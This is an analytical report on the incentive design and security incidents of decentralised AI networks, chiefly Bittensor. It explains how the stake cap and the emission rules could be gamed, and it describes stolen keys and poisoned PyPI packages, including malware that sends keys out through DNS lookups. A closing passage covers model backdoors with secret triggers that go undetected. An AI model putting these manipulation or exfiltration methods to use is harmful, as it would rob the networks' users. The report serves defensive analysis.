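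The strong link between validators' stake and rewards is also expected, since Yuma Consensus pays validators partly according to their stake. The link for miners is harder to explain, because the formula for their rewards doesn't include their own stake. Lui and Sun treat stake as the cause of the higher earnings, but a larger stake could just as well be the result, if successful miners leave their earnings staked.

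### Capping the largest stakes

Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's effective stake at the 88th percentile to make a majority harder to assemble. The richest 12% of wallets would then each count for no more than a wallet at that percentile. Applied to past data, the cap raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%.

This result depends on large holders keeping their tokens in the same wallets. Suppose a subnet has 100 wallets and the cap, set at the 88th percentile, is 100 tokens. A holder with 10,000 tokens in one wallet counts for only 100. If the holder spreads the tokens across 13 wallets, each contains 769. Provided nobody else has that much, those wallets are the richest 13%, so the cap rises to 769 and no longer reduces the holder's influence. In a subnet with 256 places, about 32 wallets would be enough. The holder would have to pay for the extra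 places and win them from other participants, but Lui and Sun don't consider this evasion or estimate its cost.

Another option is concave weighting, which gives each extra token less influence than the one before. If a wallet's stake s counts as sᵅ, with α below 1, splitting it equally among k wallets multiplies its influence by

k × (s/k)ᵅ / sᵅ = k¹⁻ᵅ

With α at 0.5, a wallet of 10,000 tokens counts as 100. The same tokens split across twenty-five wallets of 400 count as 20 per wallet, or 500 in total. Even without splitting, in Lui and Sun's tests concave weighting made a majority only two to three times harder to assemble. Proportional weighting gives no advantage to splitting, but it leaves the large holder in control. Limiting each person's influence would require finding out which wallets belong to the same person, which conflicts with anonymous membership.

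Lui and Sun also tested three ways of tying pay more closely to the performance score. Paying miners entirely by the score raised its correlation with rewards by up to 0.36, while a milder version that added a bonus of up to 20% raised it by only 0.009. They report that the stronger version cut the correlation between stake and reward by about 0.9, to around 0.05, a drop too large for the starting range of 0.50–0.80 they give for miners. A more basic objection is that all three schemes would pay more for agreement, which validators can produce by colluding or copying one another.

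### Subnets with a market price

Lui and Sun's data end on 12 February 2025 because Bittensor introduced Dynamic TAO the next day. Until then, the 64 largest validators voted on how to divide newly minted TAO, Bittensor's main token, among the subnets. *Dynamic TAO*, the white paper for the change by Rao, Dr. Nick and 0xcacti, points out that these voters had little reason to assess every subnet. They could also profit by favouring subnets where they worked, or by accepting a share of a subnet owner's revenue in return for votes.

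Under Dynamic TAO, each subnet has its own token, called alpha, and staking in a subnet means buying its alpha with TAO. An automated pool sets the price. If the pool holds τ TAO and α alpha, the price of one alpha is

p = τ / α

and each trade must leave τ × α unchanged. Suppose a pool has 1,000 TAO and 10,000 alpha, so the price is 0.1 TAO. A buyer who adds 100 TAO receives 909 alpha, because 1,100 × 9,091 is about the same as 1,000 × 10,000. The price rises by 21%, to 0.121 TAO.

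At first, each subnet's share of new TAO was proportional to the price of its alpha. Buyers and sellers, rather than voting validators, now determined the shares, so an attacker could no longer change them by bribing a few known voters. But an attacker with enough money could raise the price of a subnet's alpha directly. OAK Research's *Bittensor (TAO) and dynamic TAO (dTAO)* also warns that subnets could pay other people to stake in their pools.

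Bittensor uses a moving average of the price, so a brief spike brings little benefit. An attacker has to keep the price high for longer, but may recover the money spent doing so. The white paper specifies no trading fee, so if nobody else trades, the buyer in the example can sell the 909 alpha back for all 100 TAO. The attacker's main risk is that other holders will sell at the inflated price first.

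Staking as a purchase also exposes participants to front-running, which Bittensor tries to prevent with MEV Shield, a feature that encrypts transactions.

### Buying influence over the scores

Alpha also gives validators influence over miners' pay, so an attacker can buy voting power in a single subnet. A validator's weight is

alpha stake + w × TAO stake

where w, the TAO weight, is about 18%, according to Bittensor's *Emission*. A validator with 1,000 alpha and 10,000 TAO therefore has a weight of 2,800. The TAO part comes from stake in the root subnet, a general pool with no AI task of its own, and Bittensor counts it in every subnet where the validator operates.

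One reason Rao and colleagues included the TAO part was that newly launched pools would be small. They thought that without it, buying enough alpha to manipulate a subnet's consensus would be "trivial" for validators. This protection weakens as the subnet issues more alpha. The TAO part also gives large root validators influence in many subnets at once, and in July 2026 Bittensor reported that nearly half of all TAO was in the root subnet.

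Some pools are still small. Maymin, who discloses part-ownership of a project on Bittensor, studied 128 subnets up to March 2026. Pools in the smallest third held a median of about 540 TAO, worth $186,000 at the time. Someone who spent 540 TAO in a pool of that size would get half of its alpha and quadruple the alpha's price. Whether this gave them a majority of the subnet's stake would depend on how much alpha others held outside the pool and on the root stake, which also counts.

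From July 2026, someone with a large alpha holding could also win control of the subnet, whose owner normally receives 18% of its rewards. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) describes a system in which challengers can contest ownership by committing tokens over time. *The V446 Upgrade* (Bittensor, 2026) limits this to subnets at least a year old. Dissatisfied participants can use the system to replace a bad owner, but a rich attacker could also use it to take over a subnet.

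### Each new rule opened a new route

Bittensor has changed the way it divides new TAO several times since the end of Lui and Sun's data.

| Period | What determined a subnet's share | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| February–November 2025 | Average price of its alpha | Keep the price high or pay others to stake |
| November 2025–June 2026 | Average net inflow of TAO | Move the same money between several subnets |
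| June–July 2026 | Average price, reduced if miners' rewards went unpaid | Raise the price, or make a rival's miners go unpaid |
| From 27 July 2026 | The same, with a steep cut for less popular subnets | Push a subnet above the cut-off |

The inflow rule rewarded subnets that attracted more TAO than they lost. TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet* explains how an owner of several subnets could buy alpha in one, collect the extra rewards, sell, and move the money to the next. By the time the owner returned to the first subnet, the earlier sale would carry little weight in the average. The article doesn't report how many owners did this or how much they earned.

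The rule that replaced it in June 2026 gave each subnet a weight of

p × (1 − b)

Here p is the average price and b is the share of miners' rewards that goes to the subnet owner's accounts. A subnet that withholds half of its miners' rewards loses half of its weight. This discourages owners from collecting new TAO for a subnet that does no work. It also lets a colluding majority of validators harm a rival subnet by assigning all their scores to the owner's account, which raises b to 1 and reduces the subnet's weight to zero.

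In July, Bittensor added what it calls an emission gate. If s is a subnet's share of the total weight under the June rule, its new weight is

s × s³ / (s³ + θ³)

The cut-off θ was 0.78% in a snapshot of 126 subnets, and 32 were above it. Before rescaling, a subnet exactly at the cut-off keeps half of its weight, one with twice that share keeps 89%, and one with half that share keeps 11%. Rescaling then redistributes the weight the gate removed, so the subnet at the cut-off loses about a fifth of its TAO.

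The gate reduces the gain from manipulating the smallest subnets, which now earn very little, but makes manipulation more profitable near the cut-off. If someone adds 10% to the TAO in the pool of a subnet at the cut-off and keeps the price 21% higher, the subnet's weight rises by about 55%, compared with 21% under the June rule. Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) presents this steep reward as an incentive for growth and notes that a single block of fake trading can't move the average. An owner who can afford to hold the tokens for longer could still benefit.

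### What the newer figures measure

There appears to be no sound measurement of how concentrated validators' stake has been since February 2025. Maymin's data are useful for judging how easily a purchase moves the price, but the study's stake variable is the total alpha staked in a subnet. Two subnets with a million alpha each would look the same in the data, even if one validator held all the stake in the first and a hundred validators shared it equally in the second.

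Bittensor calculated that the gate would raise the top eight subnets' share of new TAO from 32.8% to 52.7% and reduce the effective number of subnets, based on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), from about 50 to 22. It applied the formula to one day's prices and treated every subnet as eligible, rather than using actual payments. The figures don't show whether a few wallets control the scoring within each subnet.

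A better study would measure validators' combined alpha and TAO weight on a given date, group the accounts known to share an owner, and count how many owners it takes to form a majority in each subnet. It should also report how that count changes if some of the accounts with unknown owners belong to the same person. A count would be easier to compare over time than a percentage of wallets. CoinGape's *Grayscale Advances Plans to List Bittensor ETF on NYSE Arca* reports an update that raises a subnet's capacity from 256 participants to 2,500. In a full subnet, five wallets would then make up 0.2% of participants instead of 2%, even if their share of the stake stayed the same.

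## What reported incidents show

In July 2024, a thief emptied Bittensor wallets using private keys that the victims' own software had sent to the thief. This did not require buying stake or colluding with people who had it, as controlling a subnet's scoring would. Stolen keys probably also explain the other large thefts from AI networks described below, none of which required deceiving a model or a validator.

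### The fake Bittensor release

Bittensor users manage their tokens with a software library from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), a timeline by Manifold, a company that helped contain the theft, reports that an attacker used leaked PyPI credentials to upload a fake version 6.12.2 of the library on 22 May 2024. The attacker had changed only one file, so that when a user's software opened a key, the library sent a copy of it to a server whose address closely resembled the developers' own.

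The developers released their own version 6.12.2 that evening. Their upload to PyPI produced an error, presumably because the version number was already taken. Manifold suggests that they may have missed the error because of a long upgrade of the chain. No automated check ran before the release. For about a week, people who thought they were installing the official version could get the attacker's copy.

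The thefts on 2 July came almost five weeks after that week ended. Updating the software in the meantime didn't help, since the attacker already had the keys. Users could protect themselves only by moving their tokens to a new wallet, and they had no reason to think they needed to.

On the night of the theft, the blockchain investigator ZachXBT suggested that private keys had leaked, according to The Block's *Bittensor halts network after reported security attack on wallets* (2024). The Opentensor Foundation, which developed Bittensor, then traced the theft to the fake package, through which the keys had leaked. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) reports the foundation's finding that the likely victims had downloaded the package between 22 and 29 May and then staked, delegated or transferred tokens. Neither ZachXBT nor the foundation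 explained how the attacker got the developers' PyPI credentials.

ZachXBT put the loss at about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million. There may have been an earlier victim. Rekt's *Bittensor*, an article on a site that chronicles crypto thefts, mentions a holder who lost more than 28,000 TAO, then worth $11.2 million, on 1 June. ZachXBT may have linked that theft to the same thief, and the timing is consistent with this, since it happened three days after the fake package's week ended. If the same thief was responsible, the total stolen was about $19 million and the first theft was a warning a month before the others, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for the $8 million loss.

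### Stopping the thief and stopping the chain

The foundation and Manifold published separate timelines of the evening of 2 July. Combined, they show how little time there was to respond.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Timeline |
|---|---|---|
| 19:06 | The thefts begin | Foundation |
| 19:15 | Large validators lose their tokens | Manifold |
| 19:20 | The thief starts sending TAO over a bridge to Ethereum | Manifold |
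| 19:26 | The foundation notices unusual transfers | Foundation |
| 19:31 | Manifold and the bridge's team shut the bridge | Manifold |
| 19:41 | The foundation puts the chain's validators behind a firewall and halts transactions | Foundation |

The thief got 3,000 TAO, worth about $750,000, across the bridge. The thief then sent another 10,000 TAO, worth about $2.5 million, apparently without realising that the bridge had closed, and those tokens got stuck. The people who closed the bridge deserve the credit for trapping them, since they acted ten minutes before the foundation halted the chain. Manifold attributes its part mostly to being in the right place at the right time.

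The halt probably limited the losses further, but how much is unclear. About three hours into the attack, a Discord administrator wrote that the team had "recently fully halted transactions". A block explorer cited by The Block showed the last transaction at about half past midnight, nearly five hours after the foundation says it acted. The explorer may have counted routine system entries, or the complete halt may have come later than the foundation's timeline suggests.

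The foundation said that the attack had not affected the blockchain itself and that the protocol remained secure. This is true in the sense that the thief signed valid transactions with real keys. But a small team had just stopped everyone's payments, including those of honest miners and validators, and the chain was still halted a day and a half later. If the thief had copied a user's key but not yet used it, neither of them could move the tokens. The power to halt the chain protected users this time, but the same team could also use it against them.

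### The Covenant AI dispute

The question of who controls Bittensor came up again on 9 April 2026, when Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, announced that it was leaving the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of running "decentralization theatre" while keeping effective control. Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended emissions to Covenant AI's subnets, restricted the team's moderation rights and pressured it by selling tokens.

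The next day, Steeves denied having the power to suspend a subnet's emissions, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. crypto.jobs' *Bittensor Co-Founder Addresses Governance Concerns Following Covenant AI Departure* (2026), a less reliable source, reports that he said his recent token sales were less than 1% of his holdings.

The governance documents support Dare's general complaint, since the three key holders who control pauses and upgrades all work for the Opentensor Foundation. The 2024 halt had already shown that insiders could stop the network.

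The same documents partly support Steeves on the specific charge. An upgrade takes two key holders, so Steeves couldn't have changed the emission rules this way without help. That isn't much reassurance to a subnet owner if the key holders are colleagues.

Steeves might not have needed the power to suspend emissions. Under the rule in force in April 2026, which rewarded net inflows of TAO, anyone with enough of a subnet's alpha could reduce its emissions by selling. Suppose a subnet's pool holds 20,000 TAO and has attracted 3,000 TAO in recent weeks. A large holder who sells enough alpha to take out 2,000 TAO lowers the price by 19% and cuts the net inflow by two thirds. If the holder owns tokens worth 250,000 TAO, selling just 0.8% of them could badly hurt the subnet, and the holder could still truthfully deny having any power to suspend emissions. This example shows only that the two accounts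 could both be true, not that Steeves did this.

The chain's records could settle part of the dispute, because they show how much each subnet received, when the key holders changed a rule and which accounts sold tokens. Linking an account to Steeves would take further evidence. The records don't show who removed whose moderation rights, because that happened off-chain. No one appears to have published a reconstruction of these records, so the accusation about emissions remains unproven.

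Covenant AI's conduct also drew criticism. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* reports that the company sold 37,000 TAO for about $10.2 million, or about $276 per token, after Dare's statement. That price is plausible, since TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports that TAO fell from about $337 to a low of $262. TAO Daily calls this an 18% fall, but its prices give 22%. The article raises the question of whether Dare was a whistleblower or had carried out a "rug pull", in which a project's developers sell their tokens and abandon it. Even if he profited from the sale, he could still have been right about the governance.

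An important supplier can also fall out with a company's founder, so the underlying risk carries over from centralised AI. The means of pressure in the example is new because it depends on a public market that sets a team's income day to day.

### More poisoned packages

The attack on Bittensor's software worked again in March 2026, when an attacker published an altered version, 4.0.2, of the official package that manages Bittensor keys. In *bittensor-wallet 4.0.2 Compromised on PyPI*, Likhith (2026) compared its code with the previous version and ran it under observation. StepSecurity, which sells the monitoring tool used in the test, published the article on its blog, but the article lists the changes in enough detail for others to check.

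The new backdoor was much better hidden than the one from 2024. The attacker put it in compiled code, which is hard to read, and left the public source code unchanged. It did nothing until the computer had been running for 20 minutes, since security researchers often test suspicious software on fresh machines. When a user unlocked a key, the code encrypted it and tried several ways of sending it out. If ordinary web traffic failed, it broke the key into pieces and hid them in internet address lookups, which firewalls usually allow.

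The attacker also removed the step that attaches a signed record of the package's source and how the developers built it. Users would notice the missing record only if they looked for it. Likhith recommends checking the record before installation, and fixing both the version number and the hash of the approved file so that the computer rejects any substitute.

An automated scanner from another security company, Socket, first flagged the package. Likhith says it was available for about 48 hours, but the upload and removal times in the article are 55 hours apart. Either way, the developers responded faster than in 2024, when the fake release was available for about a week. Likhith gives no figure for stolen tokens. The 2024 thief waited weeks before using the keys, so a lack of early reports wouldn't have meant users were safe.

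Some attackers publish their own malicious packages, which doesn't require the developers' credentials. In August 2025, SafeDep's *Bittensor Typosquat Campaign* recorded packages with names such as "bitensor" and "bittenso", which relied on people mistyping the real name. OSV's *MAL-2026-5330*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, describes a June 2026 package that copied text from the clipboard, where subnet operators often have their wallet recovery phrases. OSV's *MAL-2026-5680* describes another package from that month aimed at Bittensor wallet holders.

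Conventional AI software has the same weakness. PyPI (2026) reported on an attack on LiteLLM, a library that lets programs send requests to many language models. People and automated systems downloaded the altered versions more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked them. This figure doesn't measure the number of victims, since one company's systems may download a package many times a day. The victims could cancel stolen passwords, which isn't possible with blockchain private keys.

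### A master key on a rented server

0G is a blockchain for AI applications. In December 2025, an attacker stole 520,010 of its tokens, 9.93 ether and $4,200 in a dollar-linked token from a contract that distributes rewards, according to a summary of the 0G Foundation's statement by SlowMist, a blockchain security company.

The attack began with a flaw in Next.js, a popular tool for building websites. Alibaba Cloud's *Security Posture Report* dates the public warning about the flaw to 4 December and describes large-scale attacks that used it. The attacker got into 0G's systems on 5 December and emptied the contract on 11 December, so the foundation had about a day to install the fix before the break-in and almost a week after it to notice the intruder.

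According to BeyondMachines, the attacker found a private key on a rented server that managed reward payments. The key gave access to the contract's emergency withdrawal function. In a statement quoted by MEXC, the foundation admitted that it had stored the key unencrypted and called this "a practice we now know must never happen again".

An emergency withdrawal function lets a team rescue funds if it discovers a bug, but it also lets anyone who has the team's key take them. A spending limit like those proposed for agents' wallets would have reduced the loss, though it would also slow a real rescue. If the contract had required a second key, stored on a different system, the intruder could not have emptied it with just one.

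The attacker also reached other services, including one that 0G calls its alignment service, but the foundation reported only a theft of money and did not report any change to a model. The failures were in ordinary web software and careless key storage. A centralised AI company could have made both mistakes, but its bank might have stopped the payment.

### Three AI projects in one weekend

In September 2026, a single attacker hit three projects in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance: Fetch.ai, an agent network; NuNet, which shares computing power; and SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services. Protos' *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* reports that the attacker took 8.7 million genuine FET tokens from Fetch.ai's bridge. The attacker also created large amounts of other tokens without permission, including 400 million of NuNet's.

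The attacker sold the FET for about $1.2 million but got only about $420,000 for the newly created tokens, because there were few buyers for them. Half a billion units of one token sold for $30.

Protos reported about $2.25 million in realised profit from the attack, while the security company PeckShield put the unrealised profit at almost $17 million. The larger figure is based on prices the attacker could never have got for all the new tokens, and the smaller one leaves out the effect on existing holders. If a token has a supply of one billion and a thief creates another 900 million, each existing holder's share of the supply falls by 47%, even if the thief sells nothing. On a network that takes bonds in that token, the bonds would also lose value and deter less cheating.

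The number of new tokens is also uncertain. Protos reports 900 million of SingularityNET's AGIX, while BTC-ECHO's *AGIX, FET, WMTx* gives 260 million, perhaps because the attack was still going on when PeckShield supplied that count.

Stolen keys are the most likely cause, but none of these reports establishes how the attacker got in. White notes in *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects* that the attacker also took assets from sixteen wallets across the three companies, which suggests extensive access to their systems. Almost $290,000 also disappeared from a payroll contract. Fetch.ai stopped token conversions and suspended its bridge, and early findings cleared its main smart contracts. However, according to Protos, the data company Bitquery warned that most of the signing keys had not changed since the attack. If the attacker had copied those keys, suspending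 the bridge would not have been enough.

A stolen company password doesn't usually let an attacker create tokens. A thief who breaks into a firm's payroll can steal its money but can't issue new shares and sell them within the hour. The method of attack carries over from centralised systems, but the ability to create tokens increases the damage.

### The cases compared

Some failures on Bittensor's subnets involved no break-in. The reward rules failed on ORO and RESI, but neither subnet published an estimate of how much it had paid for worthless work.

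| Case | Lifecycle stage | Main cause | Reported loss | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Bittensor release, May–July 2024 | All stages | Stolen upload credentials, then stolen wallet keys | About 32,000 TAO ($8 million) | Amplified |
| 0G, December 2025 | All stages, through reward payments | Flaw in web software and an unencrypted key | 520,010 0G tokens and smaller sums | Amplified |
| Altered Bittensor wallet package, March 2026 | All stages | Tampering with an official release | No published figure | Amplified |
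| Covenant AI's exit, April 2026 | Mainly training | Disputed control over a subnet's income | TAO fell by 15–22%, depending on the report | Inherited, except for pressure through token sales |
| Fetch.ai, NuNet and SingularityNET, September 2026 | Mainly post-training | Probably stolen keys | About $2.25 million in realised profit | Amplified |
| ORO and RESI | Post-training | Reward rules that miners could exploit | No published figure | Amplified |

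Poisoning and backdoors may be under-reported in this list because they are harder to detect than theft. The owner of an emptied wallet notices the loss, and anyone can follow the tokens on the ledger. If the housing charity's model gave harmful advice only after a secret trigger word, the charity might never find out, and the ledger would record only the miner's normal pay. Someone who read tenants' letters on a rented machine might also leave no trace.

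Suppose that ten thefts and ten successful backdoors occurred, and that people discovered and reported 90% of the thefts but only 1% of the backdoors. The expected number of theft reports would be nine, and there would be about a 90% chance of no backdoor reports. A list of incidents with many thefts and no backdoors could therefore mean that backdoors almost never happen or that they are as common as thefts.

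The list also can't show whether blockchain AI networks suffer more thefts than AI companies do. A company that loses money to an intruder may keep quiet about it or settle privately with its customers, while a large transfer from a well-known wallet can attract attention within minutes.
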